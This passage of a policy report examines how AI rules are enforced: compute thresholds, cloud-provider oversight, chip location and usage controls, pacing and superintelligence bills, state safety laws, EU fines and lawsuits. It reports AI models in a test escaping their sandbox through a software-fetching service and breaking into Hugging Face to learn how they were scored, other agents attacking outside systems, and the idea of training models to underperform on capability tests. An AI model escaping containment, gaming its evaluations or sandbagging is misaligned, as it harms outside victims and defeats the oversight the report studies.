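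Developers can also stay below a threshold by training a model on a stronger model's answers, or by splitting a run between data centres. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and a small specialised model may be dangerous even if its training uses a tiny fraction of any threshold. A threshold is therefore a poor measure of danger, though it is a sensible way to choose which companies to inspect. Regulators also rely largely on the figures developers report. Ansari found no independent technical check on these figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

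### What became of the American rules

President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and owners to report computing clusters with a peak speed equal to about 100,000 H100s. In September 2024 BIS proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order still proved such reporting administratively feasible. Nobody found out how accurately a developer with something to hide would report. California's law on frontier developers uses the same 10²⁶ threshold but also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning.

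Biden's order also required the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any that were training highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not completed it when Biden left office. The proposal rested on both Biden's order and one that Trump had signed in January 2021. The export rule of November 2026 partly serves the same purpose, because the owner of a data centre abroad must know which of its customers are Chinese to tell whether it needs a licence.

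The reporting rule ended because the president changed, not because companies defied it. For an industry that dislikes a rule, waiting for a new president is much easier than deceiving inspectors.

### Four jobs for cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using cloud providers as intermediaries between the regulator and the developer, much as airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. It gives providers four roles. The last column below is an inference from the providers' interests.

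| Role | What the provider would do | Why it might be reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models and data from theft and attack | Hardly at all, since customers want this anyway |
| Record keeping | Keep records of who used how much compute | Customers prefer secrecy, but the cost is small |
| Verifying | Confirm customers' identities and compare their reports with their actual use | It could offend large customers and become liable for mistakes |
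| Enforcing | Refuse or cut off compute for customers who break the rules | It would lose revenue, and sometimes part of its own investment |

Cloud providers already collect much of the necessary information for billing. They know which chips a customer used and for how long, how the chips were connected, and how much power they drew. From this they can estimate what kind of work the customer was doing and how much compute it took. Ansari reports that software trained on such data identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But those customers were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who are.

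A cloud provider cannot see what data a customer used to train a model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, unless it has access to the customer's code. Heim and colleagues hope that future "confidential computing" services will let customers prove such details without revealing anything else. For now, a provider could tell a regulator that a large training run took place, but little about whether it was safe.

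A developer can also hide a training run by splitting it between providers. If four companies each handled a quarter of a run of 10²⁶ operations, each would see only 2.5 × 10²⁵. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, each provider would count a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at a set fraction of the threshold. This would help only if somebody added up the counts across providers, probably a government office with access to all their records.

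### When the provider owns part of the customer

Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold large stakes in the developers that rent their machines. They would probably accept a requirement to keep records, since it would cost little and burden them all equally. But a provider would probably cut off a customer as large as OpenAI only under a direct order, and the government would have to be willing to give one.

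Several of the largest developers have no outside provider to monitor them. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover compute that a company supplies to itself, so that no company can avoid them by calling its use internal. This would close the legal gap, but when Google DeepMind trains a model in Google's data centres, the record keeper and the developer still answer to the same chief executive. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together used about half of the compute used by the five leading developers at the end of 2025, and all three probably rely mostly on their own group's machines. To oversee that half, a regulator would have to inspect the developers directly.

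A cloud company that owns a stake in an AI developer won't necessarily keep quiet about it. Amazon researchers' findings about Fable 5, for example, reached the government. A cloud company that competes with its customer may even want to report it. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, and would gain if either had to stop training. It would also gain from a false accusation, so a regulator would need to check such reports itself.

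### The precedent of money laundering

Heim and colleagues cite anti-money-laundering law as a precedent. It requires banks to identify their customers, keep records, report suspicious payments and block illegal ones. These duties closely match the last three roles proposed for cloud providers. Banks had little commercial reason to do any of this, so governments used penalties to make them comply. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and paid about $3.1 billion, after leaving 92 per cent of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years. According to the US Justice Department, three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts.

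Anti-money-laundering rules appear to have had poor results. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 per cent, and probably about 0.2 per cent, of the criminal money flowing through the financial system. Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, calculated in 2020 that the rules cost criminals less than 0.1 per cent of their proceeds, while banks and other firms spent over a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recovered. Neither estimate counts crimes that people never attempted because they could not hide the money, so both understate the benefit by an unknown amount.

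The results were weak partly because regulators punish banks for failing to report suspicious payments, but seldom for sending useless reports. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023, far more than investigators could follow up. The size of the banks also mattered. HSBC avoided prosecution through a settlement, and in 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute. These banks had holding power in Khan's sense, because prosecuting them could have damaged the wider economy.

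Cloud providers would find violators more easily than banks find money launderers, because only a few dozen customers worldwide can pay for a frontier training run, while a bank has to search millions of ordinary accounts. But a cloud provider that cuts off a violator might lose one of its biggest customers, while a bank loses almost nothing when it closes a launderer's account. The chance of detection, *d*, should therefore be higher for compute than for dirty money, but the chance that punishment follows, *s*, may well be lower.

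TD Bank's penalty equals about 6 per cent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI had committed to spend on compute in 2026. OpenAI splits that money among several providers, whose profit from it is smaller than their revenue, but the comparison suggests that even a record fine might not persuade a provider to give up such a customer. American regulators also limited the growth of TD's US retail banks by capping their assets at about $434 billion. A similar cap on new data centres would probably worry a cloud provider more than a fine, and officials could easily check compliance.

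### Controls built into chips

Some researchers propose building the checks into the chips themselves, which would also cover developers that own their data centres. The most mature idea is a location check, in which a server at a known site sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

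Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips under export control. Members of both parties backed a version in the House, but Congress did not pass the bill that year. Compulsory checks would have helped in the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia's inspectors could not account for about 50,000 chips. The checks would not reveal who was using a chip over the internet.

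Nvidia has been wary of compulsory hardware controls. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions. Nvidia denied it, and within days argued publicly that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors. It presumably worries that foreign buyers who distrust American chips will turn to Huawei.

A usage meter would count the operations a chip performs, so that a regulator could compare the total with the developer's report. The H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari describes two sturdier designs:

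- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which stops working when its allowance of computation runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up half a per cent of an H100.
- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. It is easier to protect, but everything depends on one component, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down.

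Ansari rates metering as still needing research. The same study cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to spread, so a law passed in early 2027 might not take full effect until between 2032 and 2035. At recent growth rates, unmetered chips would soon make up a small share of the world's compute, but the equivalent of about 20 million H100s already existed at the end of 2025. AI companies would probably object that a meter reveals how they train their models. Google designs its own chips, so it would be metering itself.

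Remote limits go further by restricting what a chip can do. A chip might need a regularly renewed licence to run at full speed, or might connect quickly to only a few other chips, which would make a large cluster impractical. Sastry and colleagues also discuss splitting control of a risky training run between several parties, so that none could start it alone. Almost everyone who buys chips would have reason to resist such limits. A hacker who stole the licensing keys could disable data centres around the world, and few foreign governments would want Washington to hold those keys. Such limits are also among the least mature mechanisms that Ansari assessed.

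The engineering would be easier if the goal were to expose tampering rather than prevent it. Ansari recommends this standard, which nuclear inspectors already use. Evidence of tampering would probably be enough against an American company, which the government can punish, but much less useful against another state.

### Limits on the pace of progress

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as controlling when AIs above a set level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. They wrote it in response to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways of pacing AI development. Lifland and colleagues suggest that American rules could come first, and argue that these would also slow China because Chinese companies would have weaker American models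 to copy or steal.

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require developers to set and obey limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues interpret as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research.

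Limits on inputs would be the easier kind to enforce. If CAISI told a developer not to exceed twice the compute of its largest training run of the previous year, cloud records and electricity use would reveal most breaches. But a developer that discovered a better algorithm could obey the limit and still produce a far more capable model.

Limiting capabilities avoids that problem but requires an agreed way to measure them. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites the estimate. Outsiders can estimate how fast models are improving, at least after the fact and for tasks with clear goals. But a developer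 facing a penalty would have reason to dispute the choice of tasks, or to train its models to do badly on them.

Human oversight leaves records, but a log can show that an engineer approved every change to the training code without showing that she read any of them. Someone who approves 500 changes a day is presumably not reading them, and an evaluator inside the company would notice this sooner than an official who receives a yearly report. The bill's resident evaluators would therefore matter more for this rule than for any other.

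*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve the next one, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect a short delay to do much harm. But share prices move for many reasons, and investors might react differently to a 90-day wait.

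Inspectors could check whether a developer had observed a waiting period by reading its logs, which record who used which model and when. But the developer could evade the rule by using an unfinished version before the waiting period began, or by presenting a new model as an update to an old one. Rival developers would want each other to obey, but only employees can see inside their own laboratories. The open letter suggests that many employees would support the rule, so protecting those who report breaches may do more for enforcement than any control built into chips.

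### Banning superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would stop much of this work. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and reviews in place. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". A British bill has a similar aim (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

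The ban also covers any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics. One, quoted by Reason, is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors' press release said that existing models can automate such research, so by their account the leading developers would be breaking the law from its first day. Reason's article is hostile to the bill, but this is a real obstacle to enforcement. Like the Bangladeshi officials with too many absent doctors, the new agency would have to choose whom to punish or punish nobody. The penalty might make it more hesitant, since dissolving a major company would harm its customers, lenders and staff.

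The pause would be easier to enforce if the agency defined advanced development by compute. Inspectors could then look for large training runs without judging how intelligent a model was. The main difficulty would be resistance from companies, which have invested heavily in data centres expecting better models. They could still use the chips to run existing models, which would reduce their losses.

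A moratorium on new data centres would be even easier to check. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a separate bill from March, would halt their construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Nobody can hide a building site of that size, but developers could keep training in their existing data centres.

Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks the bill might attract Republican votes, and it would probably meet less resistance than the full ban. But the September bill uses the term only once and never defines it, according to Reason. An enforceable definition would have to refer to facts that inspectors can find in a company's records, such as which model wrote the training code for its successor and whether a person could have stopped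 it.

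## Do fines and lawsuits change what AI companies do?

Most AI safety laws now in force require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, and let officials fine or sue a company that doesn't. They do not limit training or block releases. The fines in American state laws are too small to affect a decision about a major product. The EU can impose much larger fines but does not appear to have fined an AI developer yet. Lawsuits under older, more general laws are slow and unpredictable, but they can cost a company more than any of these fines and can end in an order to change how it operates.

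### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's law covers only those models whose computing also cost more than $100 million, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it will prevent catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025). The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new model and, according to the law firm O'Melveny, regularly send the state assessments of the models it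 uses internally. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* adds that companies must give employees a confidential way to report safety concerns and may not retaliate against them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
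| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The maximum penalties in California's and New York's bills fell sharply during negotiations. Amendments cut the maximum in California's SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's bill originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to CCIA, a technology industry association that objected to those penalties. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul then made her approval conditional on an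 amendment that brought the law closer to California's.

Members of the public cannot sue under the New York or Illinois law. California's law also leaves the penalties to the attorney general, but it lets employees sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A busy or cautious attorney general can leave a breach unpunished, because no one else can seek the penalties.

The first public allegation that a company had breached SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber risk. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law* (2026) reported the claim. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods,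 but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California does not appear to have penalised any company under SB 53 by early December.

The dispute shows a weakness in requiring companies to keep their own promises. The attorney general can enforce a precise framework more easily than a vague one, because a company can argue about what vague terms mean. The penalty may therefore encourage companies to make vaguer promises.

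Small fines can still work for simple duties. A company gains little by failing to publish a document it has already written, so even a $1 million fine may be enough to make it publish. Supporters also see the laws mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies are trusted to design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. Such checks depend on the state learning about serious incidents, and SB 53 missed a very serious one within seven months of taking effect.

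### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers. The test network had no route to the internet except a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access.

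From there the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using stolen credentials among other methods. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. METR, which investigated independently, later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI realised its own test was the source.

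SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. During negotiations, legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm. The victim noticed the incident and both companies went public, but the state could easily never have learned of it.

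More incidents emerged over the following months. AI agents tried to hack a University of New Mexico digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, according to a lawsuit discussed below. The agents ran on models from more than one company. A rule that requires reports only after someone is injured will miss most such warnings, but a rule that covered every failed test would give a small state office more reports than it could handle.

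### Can Washington override the states?

The Trump administration opposed the state laws from the start. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* calls SB 53 an immediate target in Washington. After the Senate refused in 2025 to ban state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order that December. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states on the list.

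An executive order cannot cancel a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Congress has passed no frontier safety statute that SB 53 could conflict with. The department could argue instead that one state is regulating the whole country's commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork sold in the state, most of which comes from elsewhere. No court appears to have struck down any of the three frontier laws.

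States kept legislating despite federal opposition, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that their bills are converging on published safety frameworks. This similarity makes the laws easier to defend, because a company that complies in California has already done most of what New York and Illinois require and has a weaker argument that state rules conflict.

Republican officials are also divided. Iowa's Republican attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). Alabama's Republican attorney general issued a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). A broad federal override could weaken these officials' powers, so they have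 reason to resist it.

A private lawsuit may threaten the state laws more than the administration does. SpaceXAI is challenging another California law, AB 2013, which requires AI companies to publish a summary of their training data. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that it would have to reveal trade secrets. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports experts' fears that a broad appeals court ruling could undo other disclosure laws, even if SpaceXAI lost the case. SB 53 would be an obvious next target because it consists largely of disclosure duties.

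The legal analyst Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries instead of suing. They would still benefit if SpaceXAI won its lawsuit. One company willing to sue can therefore weaken a rule for everybody, while its competitors keep their reputation for obeying it.

### Europe's larger powers

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and respect copyright since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrections, up to withdrawing a model from the European market. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the articles that grant each power. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly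 revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which Mätzler wrote as a representative of AI developers, describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative. Developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about systemic risk. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

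In October Virkkunen disclosed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had attacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) says that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. In November the office also asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The EU AI Act allows fines for refusing to answer or giving misleading answers, which gives the companies a financial reason to cooperate.

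Lawyers disagree on whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during a test, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports. The Act regulates models on the European market and exempts most research and testing before they reach it. A company could therefore argue that the Act does not cover an unreleased model. The AI Office could reply that a developer's duty to manage systemic risk begins during development, and that customers already had some of the models involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had gone to selected customers before the attack. If the companies win this argument, European law will have the same gap as California's.

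The AI Office also depends heavily on standards that companies set for themselves. Most developers show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice, which asks them to justify their safety criteria but largely lets them choose those criteria. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused a dangerous task. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes at the task, assuming that the model could have done it. That was a cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures and make its model look safer. A regulator can't fine a company for the less cautious choice if no rule forbids it.

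Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders in November, asking for the information requests to be followed by evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results itself.

### Delay and American pressure

The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act. Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. Organisations that use such systems now don't have to assess the effects on people's rights until 2 December 2027. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models have not changed.

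European companies had lobbied for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The US government added to the pressure for delay. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. That December his trade representative named European firms, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, that could face restrictions in return. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States.

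It is hard to separate the influence of US threats from that of European governments' own worries about competitiveness. EU officials have insisted that their digital laws are not negotiable, and the Commission fined X €120 million under the EU's online content law in December 2025 despite the threats. But a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would invite retaliation against carmakers or chip buyers, who have no part in AI safety. The Commission also runs the EU's trade policy, so it would have to weigh the fine against tariffs.

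### What Ireland's fines achieved

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law in force since 2018, allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of the important cases. It fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. According to Irish press reports, the commission had imposed more than €4 billion in fines since 2020 but collected only about €20 million.

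Appeals explain most of the difference. Under Irish law, the regulator can't collect a fine until a court has confirmed it. The regulator began investigating WhatsApp, which Meta owns, in December 2018 and fined it €225 million in September 2021. WhatsApp was still contesting the case in 2026.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model regulation as a game in which companies comply, evade or leave the market, assert that technology companies have captured the Irish regulator. They give no figures to support this, but other European regulators did think the Irish regulator was too lenient. It first proposed a fine of €30–50 million for WhatsApp, and no fine in the case that eventually cost Meta €1.2 billion. The board of European privacy regulators forced it to raise the first fine and impose the second.

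The Irish regulator replied that ordering Meta to stop the data transfers was proportionate and that a fine would go too far. Its head at the time, Helen Dixon, also said her office had issued two-thirds of all privacy fines in Europe in 2022, but that total includes amounts other regulators had insisted on, which weakens her point. Still, a regulator captured by the industry would be unlikely to keep imposing record fines. The Irish record looks more like partial enforcement, in which companies lose most of the decisions but most of the money they owe goes unpaid for years.

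Ireland's data protection regulator got much faster results when it went to court before the damage was done. In August 2024 it asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its AI model, Grok. X agreed within days to suspend the practice and made the commitment permanent the next month. Meta had already paused a similar plan at the regulator's request, though it resumed in 2025 with changes. Neither company had paid a fine over these plans, but both had to interrupt projects they cared about immediately.

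The AI Act avoids some of Ireland's problems. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself, so no single country can protect the companies it hosts. A company that appeals a Commission fine also normally has to pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. Investigations can still take years.

### How large must a fine be?

For an AI company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine under SB 53 equals roughly ten minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of yearly revenue, would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' worth.

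Suppose the company discovers that its new model needs more safety work, and that the delay would cost $1 billion. (If the model is expected to raise revenue by a tenth, a delay of about ten weeks would cost that much.) Under the standard condition for deterrence, the EU's fine deters the company only if

*p* > $1 billion ÷ $1.5 billion = 2/3,

where *p* is the chance that it pays the full amount. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain. California would have to prove 1,000 separate violations to make up the difference.

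A two-in-three chance of the full fine is hard to reach. If the AI Office detected 90 per cent of such breaches but imposed the full fine in only half of the cases it detected, the chance would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent. The expected fine would be $675 million, so the company would release the model. A regulator would also rarely impose the maximum for a first offence.

The fine deters even less if it is due years later. A company that could earn 10 per cent a year on its money would value a $1.5 billion fine due in five years at $1.5 billion ÷ 1.1⁵, or about $930 million today. Even a fine that was certain to be imposed would then cost less than the delay. Growth partly offsets this, because the EU normally bases its maximum fine on revenue in the year before its decision. A company that doubled its revenue during the investigation could face a fine twice as large.

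Withdrawing a model from the EU market could cost the company much more than a fine from the Commission. If the company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, two months without European sales would cost about $1.7 billion. European businesses that relied on the model would also suffer and would press for its return. The Commission would probably find it easier to threaten a withdrawal than to maintain one, as the US government did with Fable 5.

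The calculation assumes that a company cares only about money and knows all the odds. Managers also care about their reputation, and some presumably want to prevent disasters. Others underestimate the chance of being caught, or believe that a delay would let a more reckless competitor win. These factors could raise or lower the fine needed to deter a company, but they don't make up for a fine that is a thousand times too small.

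### What California's lawsuit could compel

California announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). It sued the company on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)).

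The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. These laws are useful to him because they have no exception for safety tests and let a judge order changes as well as impose penalties.

The penalties could also be larger than SB 53's. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading statement, or each person misled, as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion, more than the EU maximum in the example above. Judges rarely impose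 penalties that large, since they must consider how serious the conduct was and what the company can afford.

A court order would probably matter more than a fine. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its test systems properly, keep people watching them, and report every escape to the state. If the company disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt without a new investigation. But the judge would have to define adequate isolation and monitoring in terms that both sides could apply, and no agreed standard exists. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that many frontier companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test. An order to follow industry practice might therefore change little.

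The nuisance claim may not succeed. California has used the same law successfully against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards removing it from homes. But Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against Johnson & Johnson over opioids in 2021, ruling that the state had applied nuisance law too broadly. OpenAI can argue that one attack, which Hugging Face stopped, is very different from lead paint in thousands of homes. California will point to the other incidents, including the more than 80 times OpenAI admits it lost control of its agents during testing.

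That admission also shows how an investigation can inform the public. Outside researchers had no way to obtain the number, but OpenAI gave it to the attorney general's office, and the public learned it from the complaint. A lawsuit lets the state demand emails and test records and question employees under oath. Some of this material may become public at trial, and other regulators, customers and people harmed in similar incidents could then use it.

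OpenAI has handed over little so far. Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld details of the full range of incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That last point is partly fair, but a company cannot easily excuse its own failures by pointing to those of others.

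OpenAI made at least some of these changes before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit did not cause all of them. The embarrassment of the attack, the threat of legislation and the company's own interest in controlling its models may have mattered as much. The case could also take years. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016 and did not secure its penalties until 2023. Because AI changes so fast, the final verdict matters less than an early hearing, where a judge can grant a temporary order if the state shows that waiting would be dangerous.

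### Other lawsuits against AI companies

The other states' lawsuits mostly concern harm to people who use ChatGPT. In June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The state alleges that the chatbot assisted mass shooters and exposed users to risks of addiction and suicide. It seeks penalties under laws on unfair trade practices, defective products, nuisance and negligence (Mak, *OpenAI hit with lawsuit by Florida AG over AI risks*, 2026). By mid-November at least eight states had sued, according to Boone. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them.

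These cases could force OpenAI to check users' ages, add warnings, or change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but they would be unlikely to change how it tests an unreleased model. OpenAI could make most of the changes to ChatGPT without delaying its next model, so it has less reason to resist them. Juries understand a teenager's death more easily than a flaw in a test network, which gives the states a stronger position in settlement talks.

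Consumer protection law could still apply to the test network. The 15 states that wrote to OpenAI in August said the Hugging Face attack might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). But the legal connection is less direct, because Hugging Face's customers did not buy anything from the models that attacked it.

Four nonprofit organisations have brought a wider case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order. An order against all five would remove the objection that OpenAI alone is being punished, and none of them could gain by ignoring a safeguard that the others had to adopt.

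The organisations first have to show that they have a right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to prove that an unfair practice cost them money or property. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation may qualify if it diverts staff time to counter a threat to its mission. The nonprofits can argue that they meet this test, but the five wealthy defendants can dispute it, which could delay the case before the court considers AI safety.

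California had already used its supervision of charities to obtain safety commitments from OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its nonprofit-controlled business into a more conventional company, and a great deal of promised investment depended on the change. The attorney general, who supervises charities, could have gone to court to stop it. After an 18-month investigation that included extensive negotiations, he let it proceed in return for concessions, including commitments to prioritise safety and to stay in the state (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)).

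The attorney general got concessions from OpenAI without a lawsuit in 2025, but received redacted messages in response to subpoenas a year later. This is probably because OpenAI needed something quickly in 2025 and can now wait. The earlier commitments have not prevented the present dispute, which suggests that a general promise to prioritise safety is hard to enforce unless it specifies what the company must do.

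### Liability, investors and insurers

Private claims can cost more than government fines. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites, about a year after the first authors sued. That equals the maximum EU fine for the imaginary company above, though Anthropic was much smaller at the time. The lawsuit was a credible threat because copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work deliberately copied, and the case covered nearly half a million works.

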